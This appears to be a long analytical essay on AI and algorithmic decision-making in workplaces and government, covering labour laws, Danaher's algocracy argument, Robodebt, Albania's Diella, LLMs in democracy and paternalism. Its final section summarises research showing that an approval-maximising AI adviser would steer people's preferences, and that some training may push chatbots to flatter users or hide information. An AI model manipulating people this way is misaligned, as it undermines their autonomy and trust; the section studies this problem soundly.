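A manager's best reason to overrule the software is that she has information it lacks. For example, she might know that one resident with dementia sleeps only when a particular carer is on duty. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all such local knowledge, so the people who have it should decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case because much of that knowledge can now be recorded and processed centrally.

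Their model has a head office and two local managers, though it could equally describe a dispatcher and two field technicians. Each party works on things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what residents need, and works harder when she expects a larger share of the value this creates. The parties first agree who will own each branch's assets. They later split what they create using the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join the business. In half of these orders, a manager joins before head office and has only what she can produce alone, so owning her branch strengthens her bargaining position.

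The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable her extra effort becomes when head office directs both branches together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without head office. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her incentive to make an effort is proportional to:

central ownership: λ ÷ 6

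local ownership: 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Head office also has a stronger incentive when it owns the branches, so central ownership creates more total value whenever this condition holds. To meet the condition, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.3 times as valuable if she could get 10% of the value alone, and more than 2.5 times as valuable if she could get half. Central ownership may still create more total value below these thresholds, for instance if head office's own effort matters a great deal.

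This reasoning assumes that head office can use a branch without its manager's knowledge. In the Hayekian version of the model, only the manager can hold that knowledge, and the branch's assets are useless without it. Head office then gains nothing from owning the branch, and local ownership always creates more value. But if an AI model can learn what the manager knows from care notes, call transcripts and sensor data, head office can own that knowledge too, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

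Head office also has to process all this information. If there are N branches and it can handle K of them at a time, central ownership is certain to win when:

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)].

With 20 branches and local autonomy of 0.1, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 4.4 if head office can handle five branches, but only by more than 1.1 if it can handle all 20. AI that reads more and works faster increases the number of branches head office can handle.

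The argument depends on strong assumptions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider future AI that can do all human cognitive work. They assume the parties choose whichever arrangement creates the most total value, but total value doesn't measure how much the carer receives or how she feels at work. They also assume that coordination has the same multiplier in every branch and that local managers cannot form a coalition without head office, which rules out the kind of joint bargaining that unions do.

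The model also covers only one round of decisions. A manager whose knowledge will belong to head office has less reason to acquire it, so head office's records of what managers know might become out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may invest less in their own skills, and mention this as one way that economic centralisation could weaken democracy.

Some knowledge will probably stay local. People are still better at reading faces and voices, and software does worst on rare cases, where it has little data. Firms may prefer local decisions in turbulent times, and customers may want a human to make certain decisions whatever the cost. AI can also give local staff knowledge that used to sit at head office, which in the model can make local control newly feasible. A night carer with a good medical assistant might safely decide something that used to need a call to a supervisor.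 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect decisions to be centralised when branches depend heavily on one another.

Managers were carrying out decisions made by software before modern AI. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

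These cases show that information technology can shift decisions away from local managers. They are weaker evidence of what AI will add, and retail chains may have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper purchasing. The OECD survey points the other way, since managers thought the tools had increased their autonomy. But the managers might be comparing their freedom with what they had before they had good data, and their tools are far weaker than the AI in the model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. Their model does not cover how such a shift would affect people's influence over the wider economy.

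Unions are the most obvious check on algorithmic management, but few are ready to act as one. Desmarais reports that 23 collective agreements across Europe mention algorithmic management. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told her that many unions lack the expertise to negotiate about it, and that enforcement of existing agreements is very low.

### What California's law forbids

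On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision, and can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, name a contact person and, if she asks, describe the data it used about her.

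This would help the carer only if her manager checked more than the timecards. The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the score. A manager could confirm the ten missed shifts from the clock-in records without opening the leave file. A stricter earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" even when a system had only assisted the decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

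The law does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that courts will have to. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. The law gives employees no direct right to sue, although some may try to sue under a separate California statute on labour violations.

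The law's human-review rule doesn't cover most algorithmic management. A broader bill would have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025, complaining of "unfocused notification requirements" on firms that use harmless tools, HR Dive reported. Under the version he signed, the carer's warning needs a human reviewer, but the low score and the loss of her night shifts may not, unless they count as discipline. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

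### What Europe's directive forbids

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further but covers fewer workplaces. It bars platforms from dismissing people by algorithm, monitoring their private conversations, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will join a union, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) adds that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Workers can contest significant decisions and demand that a human review them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing their systems. This consultation takes place before anyone has been harmed, whereas California's notice comes with the decision.

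The directive also presumes that someone is an employee if the platform directs and controls her work. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise, and that actual practice, including any automated monitoring, matters more than the wording of the contract. Algorithmic management can therefore be evidence that a courier classed as self-employed is an employee.

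The EU's directive on platform work applies only to businesses that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated monitoring or decision-making, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. A carer who gets her visits through an app could be covered, but a care home's ordinary employee would not be, even if the app and the home used identical scoring software. General data protection law gives the home's employee some rights, such as asking for the data a company holds about her. The EU's AI Act won't help her if the software follows fixed rules and isn't AI. The European Trade Union Confederation wants a separate directive covering every workplace.

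Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports, although some other countries already had parts of it in place. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. Workers can generally rely on a directive against a private company only once their country has passed a law to implement it, so most of the roughly 43 million people who do platform work in the EU do not yet have its full protection.

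The European Commission can take governments that miss the directive's deadline to court, where they risk fines. The laws these governments eventually pass may also be weak, because the directive leaves each country to define direction and control. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections for workers in other sectors.

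## Machine decisions in government and the question of legitimacy

The carer whose score fell could look for another employer, but she has only one tax office and one welfare agency, and both can take money from her by force. Political philosophers therefore ask whether a public decision is legitimate, meaning whether the body that imposes it has the right to do so. A decision can be correct without being legitimate, for example when a usurper sets a sensible tax.

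John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that governments put this right at risk when they rely on algorithms. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for rule in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions, not for machines seizing power. The idea comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who held that people are steered by prices in a market, regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. One office can combine all three. A tax agency might have software recommend whom to audit, let it issue summonses that staff can stop, or leave staff out entirely.

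### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, which is rule by those who know best. Suppose some public decisions are better than others regardless of the procedure that produced them, for instance because they save more lives, and some people are better than the rest at recognising these decisions. If a procedure's legitimacy depends only on its outcomes, then giving those people most of the power seems to make a society's procedures more legitimate.

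Estlund rejects this conclusion. According to Danaher, Estlund holds that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that the people subject to them can understand. Experts may fail to provide such reasons because they can't put their judgement into words or because the public can't follow it. People may also keep deferring to a group after everybody has forgotten why it deserved their trust.

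Estlund had in mind a fixed class of generally able people. Danaher thinks the same problem arises whenever a society favours any decision-maker for its supposedly superior knowledge, and software can fill that role too. His own argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
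3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

The first premise depends on what legitimacy is. Danaher judges procedures by both their results and how they treat people. He finds neither test appealing on its own, since the first might require approving of cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, and the second might require approving of a respectful process that ends in disaster. He also holds that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a procedure uses, though they needn't follow every detail. Knowing only that a program looks for likely tax evaders, for example, isn't enough.

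Danaher gives three grounds for the second premise, which is a factual claim. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. When a program learns its rules from data, even its makers often can't tell why it produced a result. New programs also run on top of older ones, and no single person has examined the whole system that produces the result. He compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The purpose is easy to understand and the method wastes less, but workers can't find anything without the software.

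The first premise sets a minimum level of participation, while the second is only that participation declines. A government could reduce participation a little and still leave enough, so the argument establishes a threat to legitimacy but does not show that any particular system is illegitimate. The "must" in the first premise is also in some tension with Danaher's mixed theory. If good results can make up for a weaker procedure, then participation is one consideration among others, and a sufficiently accurate machine might make up for its loss.

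### Resistance and accommodation

One response is to block or dismantle algocratic systems, as the writer Evgeny Morozov has urged. Danaher doubts this is practical, because the technology that feeds these systems data is everywhere and people barely notice it. He also doubts it is desirable, because an understaffed tax agency can use software to find evasion that its officers would miss, and in some fields algorithms predict better than human experts.

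Resistance to machine decisions might also protect unfair treatment. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests that privileged majorities dislike automated profiling partly because they could rely on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce those biases. He concludes that any loss of participation has to be weighed against possible gains in accuracy and fairness.

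The alternative is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and finding some way to keep people involved. Danaher considers four proposals.

| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Officials or courts can overrule the output | Nobody can review what nobody can interpret, and where experts can, power passes to the experts |
| Drugs or implants that improve thinking | More people could follow complex systems | Modest improvements are too small for systems with billions of data points |
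| Recording devices turned on the authorities | Citizens gain evidence of how officials treat them | A recording doesn't explain an algorithm |
| A personal algorithm for everyone | It explains the state's systems to its user | Users depend on whoever built it, and may simply defer to it |

He also discusses a more fanciful version of the last proposal, in which people merge their minds with the machines, which might leave no separate individuals for a liberal state to respect. He thinks the most viable answer may be to allow by law only systems that the ablest humans can review, and to bring everybody else up to that level by improving their tools or their minds. He is pessimistic about achieving this in time.

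People now have personal algorithms in the form of chatbots. A resident of the care-home city can paste the council's ranking formula into one and ask why her mother is in 90th place. If the council keeps the formula secret, the chatbot's answer will only be a guess. To support his worry about deference, Danaher drew on chess, where top players paired with a computer could do worse because they second-guessed it. The experiments on writing assistants also support this worry, since they show how readily people leave a machine's text unchanged.

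### Is opacity itself a wrong?

Suppose two cities rank their care home applicants identically and neither makes a mistake. One applies a published rule, and the other uses a neural network that nobody can interpret. Danaher's view implies that the second city's decisions are less legitimate. A critic could reply that opacity matters only when it causes officials to violate rights or duties. For example, an opaque program might hide discrimination against a deaf man, or leave a rejected family with no stated reasons to challenge on appeal. If auditors and courts can rule out such wrongs, the critic would have no remaining objection to the neural network.

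This reply is strong because it explains why a warehouse that nobody can navigate seems harmless while a similar welfare office does not. It also offers governments ways to deal with systems that are hard to explain, such as testing them on different groups and compensating people for errors.

But the reply depends on which duties a government has. If it owes reasons to everyone it coerces, the second city wrongs the deaf man even when his place in the queue is right, because it can't tell him why he is there. The critic and Danaher would then agree about most coercive decisions. Their real disagreement is about whether people are owed reasons for anything beyond catching mistakes. Even if they aren't, audits are an imperfect substitute for giving reasons, because auditors test for the errors they think of, and the people affected often notice different ones if they know what the decision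 was based on.

Another objection is that citizens don't understand much of existing government either. Few could explain how their pension is calculated or why a regulator approved a medicine. Danaher accepts this, but he regards reliance on experts as a compromise we should move beyond if we can. He adds that data-mining may widen the gap between those who control the systems and everybody else.

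His answer is rather weak. If existing states are legitimate even though most people understand little of what they do, then his standard is too strict. If they aren't, then algorithms have only made an old problem worse. A better answer is that somebody can usually understand a decision on the citizen's behalf. A lawyer can read the pension rules, and an opposition politician can question the regulator. When a system is uninterpretable, there may be no such person. Legitimacy would then require that people independent of the government can see and understand the reasons for a decision, even if most citizens never look. An accurate neural network could fail this test, and so could a simple program whose operators hide how it works.

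### The debts Australia had to repay

From 2016 the Australian government used a simple program, known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The program contained no machine learning and was not AI in the modern sense, but it shows what can happen when officials automate a coercive decision.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records often gave only an annual total. The program spread that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. The program divides her A$26,000 by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight,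 it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a total debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips several years old.

When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

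| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The government begins to issue automated debt notices on a large scale |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, rules that averaging alone can't prove a debt |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton sues with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the government drops her debt before the court can rule |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone and concedes in court that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful |
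| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves the class-action settlement |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million in compensation |

In principle, anyone with a debt could contest it by asking the agency for a review and then appealing to the tribunal. But a tribunal ruling settled only that person's case. The government could have appealed Carney's ruling to the tribunal's second tier, and the question could then have gone to the Federal Court. It neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, the next person had to argue the case from the beginning. Getting the government to concede in open court took another two years and eight months, and lawyers who represented the claimants for free.

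Robodebt complicates Danaher's account of where opacity comes from. The averaging was simple arithmetic, so a ban on uninterpretable models would not have prevented the scheme. A duty to publish adverse rulings and act on them might have ended it in 2017. The case also doesn't help decide between Danaher and his critics. They would all condemn it, because the debts were inaccurate and unlawful, and the people who received them had little chance to find out why. A better test would be a system that decides accurately and lawfully but whose decisions can't be explained.

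### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced what could have become such a system. He said that Diella, a virtual assistant, would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain official documents. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Council of Ministers' page, as quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

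Tenders have long been a source of corruption scandals in Albania, so the case for automating them to get better results was unusually strong. But Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details of how humans would oversee Diella or what would stop people from manipulating it. Even a program that scores bids fairly might not be enough, because an official can write a tender's requirements so that only a friend's company meets them.

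Diella never received the legal power to award anything. The 16-member cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved did not include it. The German broadcaster DW reported that the decree instead gave Prime Minister Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Unlike a human minister, Diella cannot disagree with the prime minister or resign.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul these parts of the decrees. The Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, more than a year after the decrees, and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the Court declined to examine the merits for two reasons. The decrees addressed one person, Rama, so they contained no general rule for the Court to review. The members of parliament also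 lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because nobody had infringed their own powers.

The opposition lost, but the Court did not treat Diella as a minister. It described Diella as a platform that helps to process procurement data, has no legal personality and cannot act independently. Since there was no office-holder, the Court reasoned, the constitutional rules on who may hold office did not apply. The two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the Court should have decided the merits. In their view, a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image.

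The Court also set conditions for any public use of AI, summarised in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Any such use needs a clear and foreseeable legal basis, particularly where it could affect people's rights. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, guard against algorithmic bias and be able to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with the data. The official or body that the law gives the power always remains responsible, and cannot use the technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility. It is unclear how firmly these conditions bind future governments, because the Court stated them in a case it did not decide on the merits. One judge who agreed with the result objected that the Court had gone beyond what the applicants asked.

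Later in November, Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement in which AI has a smaller role. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that companies no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually.

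As of late 2026, Diella is an assistant listed as a minister on the government's website. It holds no legal office, and its role in procurement is still mostly planned. The government's Media and Information Agency reports in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* that Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, has spoken of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of the following year.

Manual checks would improve on the original announcement because a losing bidder could find out why it lost. Their value will depend partly on whether a bidder can complain before the government signs the contract. Rama also wants local government to move to the central system (Kokonozi, 2026, *Rama*). If many councils do so, they may buy more cheaply, but one faulty risk score could shut a company out of contracts across the country.

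### Where language models belong in a democracy

Danaher wrote about programs that find patterns in data, before language models could draft a policy or argue for it. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) reviewed projects that use these newer models, most of them from the year or so after GPT-4's release in 2023. They found models in four roles: summarising what people say, aggregating their opinions, representing individuals by predicting their choices, and facilitating discussion.

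They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making. In actual democracies, power and resources are unequal, and people disagree deeply about morals and politics. Under these conditions, they argue, societies need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests, and a model's prediction of what people would accept should not replace them. They also object to automating any part of democracy that is valuable in itself. If voting matters partly because citizens do it together, a resident loses something when a program votes for her, even if it votes correctly.

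Better technology doesn't resolve this objection. In a test of generative social choice, the method that gives each sizeable group its own statement, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". This shows that the model described people's opinions well, but not that a description can replace a vote.

Lazar and Manuali think language models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups around shared concerns and hold their leaders to account. On this view, the night worker may ask a chatbot to explain the council's three schemes or help her organise other families, but the chatbot should not rank the schemes on her behalf.

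The line between formal and informal is less secure than this suggests. Chatbots and writing assistants can shift what people believe and therefore how they vote, so a slanted assistant could affect more votes than a flawed summary in a council office. There is still a reason to draw the line there, because a resident can compare several chatbots and ignore them all, but she can't choose which council binds her. The harder cases are in between, such as sorting consultation responses. This is part of a formal process, but Lazar and Manuali grant that civil servants who do it by hand plausibly lose information and introduce bias.

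The weight of these objections also depends on what one means by democracy. Henrik Skaug Sætra, Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh complain in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) that AI researchers use the word with little regard for its political meaning. On a minimal model, democracy is a way for voters to remove their rulers peacefully, so an opaque program for awarding tenders is acceptable as long as voters can tell who is responsible for it and vote them out. A deliberative democrat would ask whether people could hear and challenge the reasons for an award. A participatory democrat thinks taking part is good for citizens and their communities, so even a transparent and accurate program is a loss if it leaves citizens nothing to do.

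Sætra has also defended a large role for machines in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of AI* (2020), which considers a government in which AI devises and carries out policy. He argues that objections based on participation, transparency and accountability are not enough to reject such a government, provided that people keep control of society's basic goals and can step in. That condition is demanding because a goal such as "care for those in greatest need" gives very little guidance until somebody decides how to measure need. In the care-home city, most of the political dispute is about that measurement.

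### What each view requires

| View | What makes a machine-assisted decision legitimate | An accurate tool that nobody can interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Only results count | It decides better than the available alternatives | Legitimate |
| Opacity matters only through rights and duties | It violates no one's rights, and audits and appeals work | Legitimate, unless the state owes people reasons |
| Danaher | People can take part and can scrutinise the factors it uses | Less legitimate, though its results also count |
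| Minimal democracy | Voters can identify and remove those responsible | Legitimate if someone clearly answers for it |
| Deliberative democracy | People can hear the reasons and challenge them | Not legitimate |
| Lazar and Manuali | The formal procedure is fair and transparent, and language models stay out of it | Not acceptable in place of such a procedure |

The care-home city could meet most of these conditions at once. Its councillors would debate and adopt a ranking rule in public, and ordinary software would only apply it. Each applicant would receive the facts the software used about her, and a named official could correct them before anyone lost a place. If an appeal exposed a mistake in the rule, the city would have to reopen every similar case, which Australia failed to do in 2017.

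A participatory democrat would still want residents to help write the rule. Someone who cares only about results might object that a published rule misses patterns a neural network could find, so some applicants will wait longer. The city could investigate this by running both methods on past applications before giving up a rule that people can read.

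## When AI decides what is good for people

Someone who judges public decisions only by their results might let an AI overrule a vote if the AI's policy would leave the voters better off. This would be paternalism, and the classic objection to it comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people, never solely for the adult's own good.

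Suppose a town votes to let its bars stay open until 3 a.m., but the council's AI adviser recommends closing them at midnight. The adviser correctly forecasts that this would reduce drinking, fights and spending on policing. Theorists of paternalism disagree about whether the council would wrong anyone by following the advice.

### Whose good and whose judgement

Under Mill's principle, the council may close the bars early to protect passers-by from fights, but not to protect drinkers from themselves. The cost of policing is a harder reason to classify. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* cites a Rhode Island court that upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets because injured riders might come to depend on public money. Dworkin calls this reasoning very dubious. Almost any risky habit costs the public something, so a council that could always cite cost as a reason could regulate most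 of what Mill wanted to protect.

Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's principle. The first is that people know their own interests better than officials do, so compulsion usually does more harm than good. The second is that forcing an adult to do something for her own good denies her standing as an independent person, even if the choice made for her is wise. A very accurate AI adviser would weaken the first argument, since it might predict the effects of late opening better than any resident could, but it would not affect the second.

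Under Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because it believes this will promote her good. Closing the bars for the drinkers' health meets these conditions, but closing them to prevent fights does not. The bar owners would also lose business for their customers' sake. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because it restricts people other than those it protects, and he suggests it may need a stronger justification.

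Compulsion can also serve people's interests without being paternalistic. Each bar owner might prefer to close at midnight but stay open because her customers would otherwise go next door. A rule that made every bar close at midnight would give the owners what they already want but cannot get alone. If the adviser recommends midnight for this reason, the council can ask the owners whether they want the rule.

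A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that people are choosing voluntarily and know what they are doing. Mill would let someone stop a stranger from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, but once the stranger knows about the danger, he may cross. Similarly, the council could postpone late opening until residents had seen the injury forecasts, then hold another vote and accept the result. A hard paternalist would sometimes overrule even an informed vote.

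Jessica Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* reviews several problems with soft paternalism, an apparent compromise that allows interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough. Choices are voluntary to different degrees, and whoever sets the threshold can use it against groups they already mistrust. An AI adviser might, for example, rate young drinkers as too impulsive to know what they want. Some people also value being able to act on impulse, such as on a night out.

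According to Begon, Seana Shiffrin thinks the wrong of paternalism lies in substituting one's own judgement for someone else's. A acts paternalistically towards B if A does this because she thinks her judgement is better, and the matter concerns B's interests or is legitimately B's to control. A need not force B to do anything. She might refuse to help him put up shelves because she thinks he should learn carpentry and won't do so without a push. She also need not act for B's own good. Shiffrin's example is a park ranger who stops a climber to spare the climber's spouse grief, though few other philosophers agree that this is paternalistic.

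The table applies three of these accounts to the town.

| What happens | Mill | Dworkin | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council overrules the vote to protect drinkers' health | Wrong | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| It overrules the vote to prevent fights | Permissible | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic only if opening hours are the residents' to decide |
| It overrules the vote to spare drinkers' families worry | Unclear, since worry may not count as harm | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
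| The adviser leaves 3 a.m. off the list of options for the residents' own good, and nobody notices | Not covered, since nobody uses force | Paternalistic if hiding an option interferes with autonomy | Paternalistic |

Shiffrin's account is the most demanding of the three. It covers an adviser that narrows people's choices without forbidding anything, a risk the other two can leave out. But the account depends on motives, and it isn't clear that software has any. If software has none, the disrespect must come from people, such as a developer who trained the adviser to favour health over what users ask for, or councillors who adopt its advice because they think the residents chose badly.

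Jonathan Quong, whose rival account Begon also describes, thinks paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions, and someone who only lacks information through no fault of her own has shown none of these failings. If the adviser's case for midnight rests on injury figures that residents have never seen, the council can act on them without insulting anyone's judgement. It can also publish the figures, and Shiffrin thinks such open persuasion respects people's agency. George Tsai replies that giving someone even good reasons can be paternalistic if she hasn't yet had a chance to think for herself. An adviser that sends every resident thirty arguments on the day the council announces the vote might be paternalistic in this way.

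### Nudges that adjust to each person

An adviser can also steer people without overruling them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the way someone presents options "choice architecture". It includes the order of the options, their wording and what happens if people do nothing. A nudge is any feature of this presentation that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing its cost. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level.

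The town's voting form could list midnight first or have it already ticked. It could say that 95% of weekends would pass without a serious injury, or that 5% would have one. These two statistics are equivalent, but people respond differently to them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

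Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism because it leaves people free to choose and tries to help them reach goals they already have. They point out that some choice architecture is unavoidable, since every form has to list something first. Dworkin doubts that most nudges are paternalistic, because a warning label or a default setting that people can easily change doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Critics reply that people often don't notice nudges, and that many nudges exploit poor reasoning instead of correcting it.

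Disclosing a nudge may address some of these complaints. In a study of end-of-life care, a default choice worked just as well when people knew that someone had picked it for its effectiveness. But public reaction is a poor test of whether a nudge is manipulative. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left and right generally accepted nudges when the examples suited their politics and opposed them when the examples didn't.

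Karen Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, argues that data analysis makes nudges much more powerful. She compares a speed bump with Google Maps, both of which drivers are free to ignore. The bump is the same for everyone, so it slows down ambulances too. When a driver misses a turn, Google Maps works out a new route from her position and the current traffic. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually readjusts to the individual.

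Hypernudges use feedback in three ways. Suppose the town consults its residents through an app. If a nurse responds to injury figures and a shopkeeper to the cost of broken windows, the app shows each of them more of the same. It also records their reactions, which the council could reuse in another consultation. Finally, if residents across the town start ignoring messages about health, the app changes what it shows the nurse.

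Yeung argues that this kind of influence is extraordinarily strong, but she does not measure it. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt her claim, since the number of facts in a chatbot's answers mattered more than personalisation. She is also concerned about scale, because one hypernudge on Facebook can affect millions of people at once, while a speed bump affects one or two vehicles.

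Personalisation also makes public scrutiny harder. Sunstein says that officials should not hide their choice architecture from the public. A newspaper can print the town's paper form and point out that midnight comes first. If the app shows 10,000 residents 10,000 different versions, the nurse learns very little about how it is steering her from a general notice that it "personalises content". Yeung argues that notice and individual consent do not settle whether such techniques are legitimate.

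### When a system changes the people who judge it

A nudge is supposed to help people reach their own goals, but a system that adjusts to someone for months might change those goals. If people later approve of the result, the system's influence may have caused their approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

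Developers usually represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, which scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues use a family of functions, written R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for everything about a person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI's action can change θ as well as the world. Over two years, the total score is

R_θ(year 1) + R_θ(year 2),

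and someone has to decide which θ to use in each year.

Suppose the town's adviser can either follow the vote or steer residents towards midnight closing. Under their original preferences, residents value each year of late opening at 3 points and each year of midnight closing at −4. Steering changes those preferences by the second year, and residents then value midnight closing at 12 points a year.

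| Whose preferences score the policy | Follow the vote | Steer towards midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Residents as they were at the start | 3 + 3 = 6 | −4 − 4 = −8 |
| Residents as they are in each year | 3 + 3 = 6 | −4 + 12 = 8 |
| Residents as they are at the end | 3 + 3 = 6 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

The original residents would reject steering, but the residents changed by it would give it the highest score in the table. An adviser that maximises approval each year would steer, and one that maximises approval at the end would have even more reason to.

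Planning further ahead can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is irreversible, adding up approval over a long enough period favours influencing people if they would be more satisfied on average afterwards. Even if the first year of midnight closing scored −100, steering would have the higher total from the thirteenth year. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution either, because clickbait brings immediate gains and users lose trust only later.

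Carroll and colleagues argue that some current training methods resemble these scoring rules. Recommendation systems usually learn from clicks as they happen, which is similar to scoring year by year. Chatbot developers ask people to compare finished answers, which is closer to asking the residents at the end and may encourage chatbots to flatter people or hide information. These arguments are about incentives in simplified models and don't measure how often systems manipulate people.

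Each of the eight standards they compare either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious. If the adviser always serves the residents' original preferences, it can hold them to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Another standard allows only policies that every reachable version of the residents would rate at least as highly as having no adviser. In this example, that rules out steering because the original residents would score it −8 instead of 6. The adviser can then only follow the vote, as the town would have done without it.

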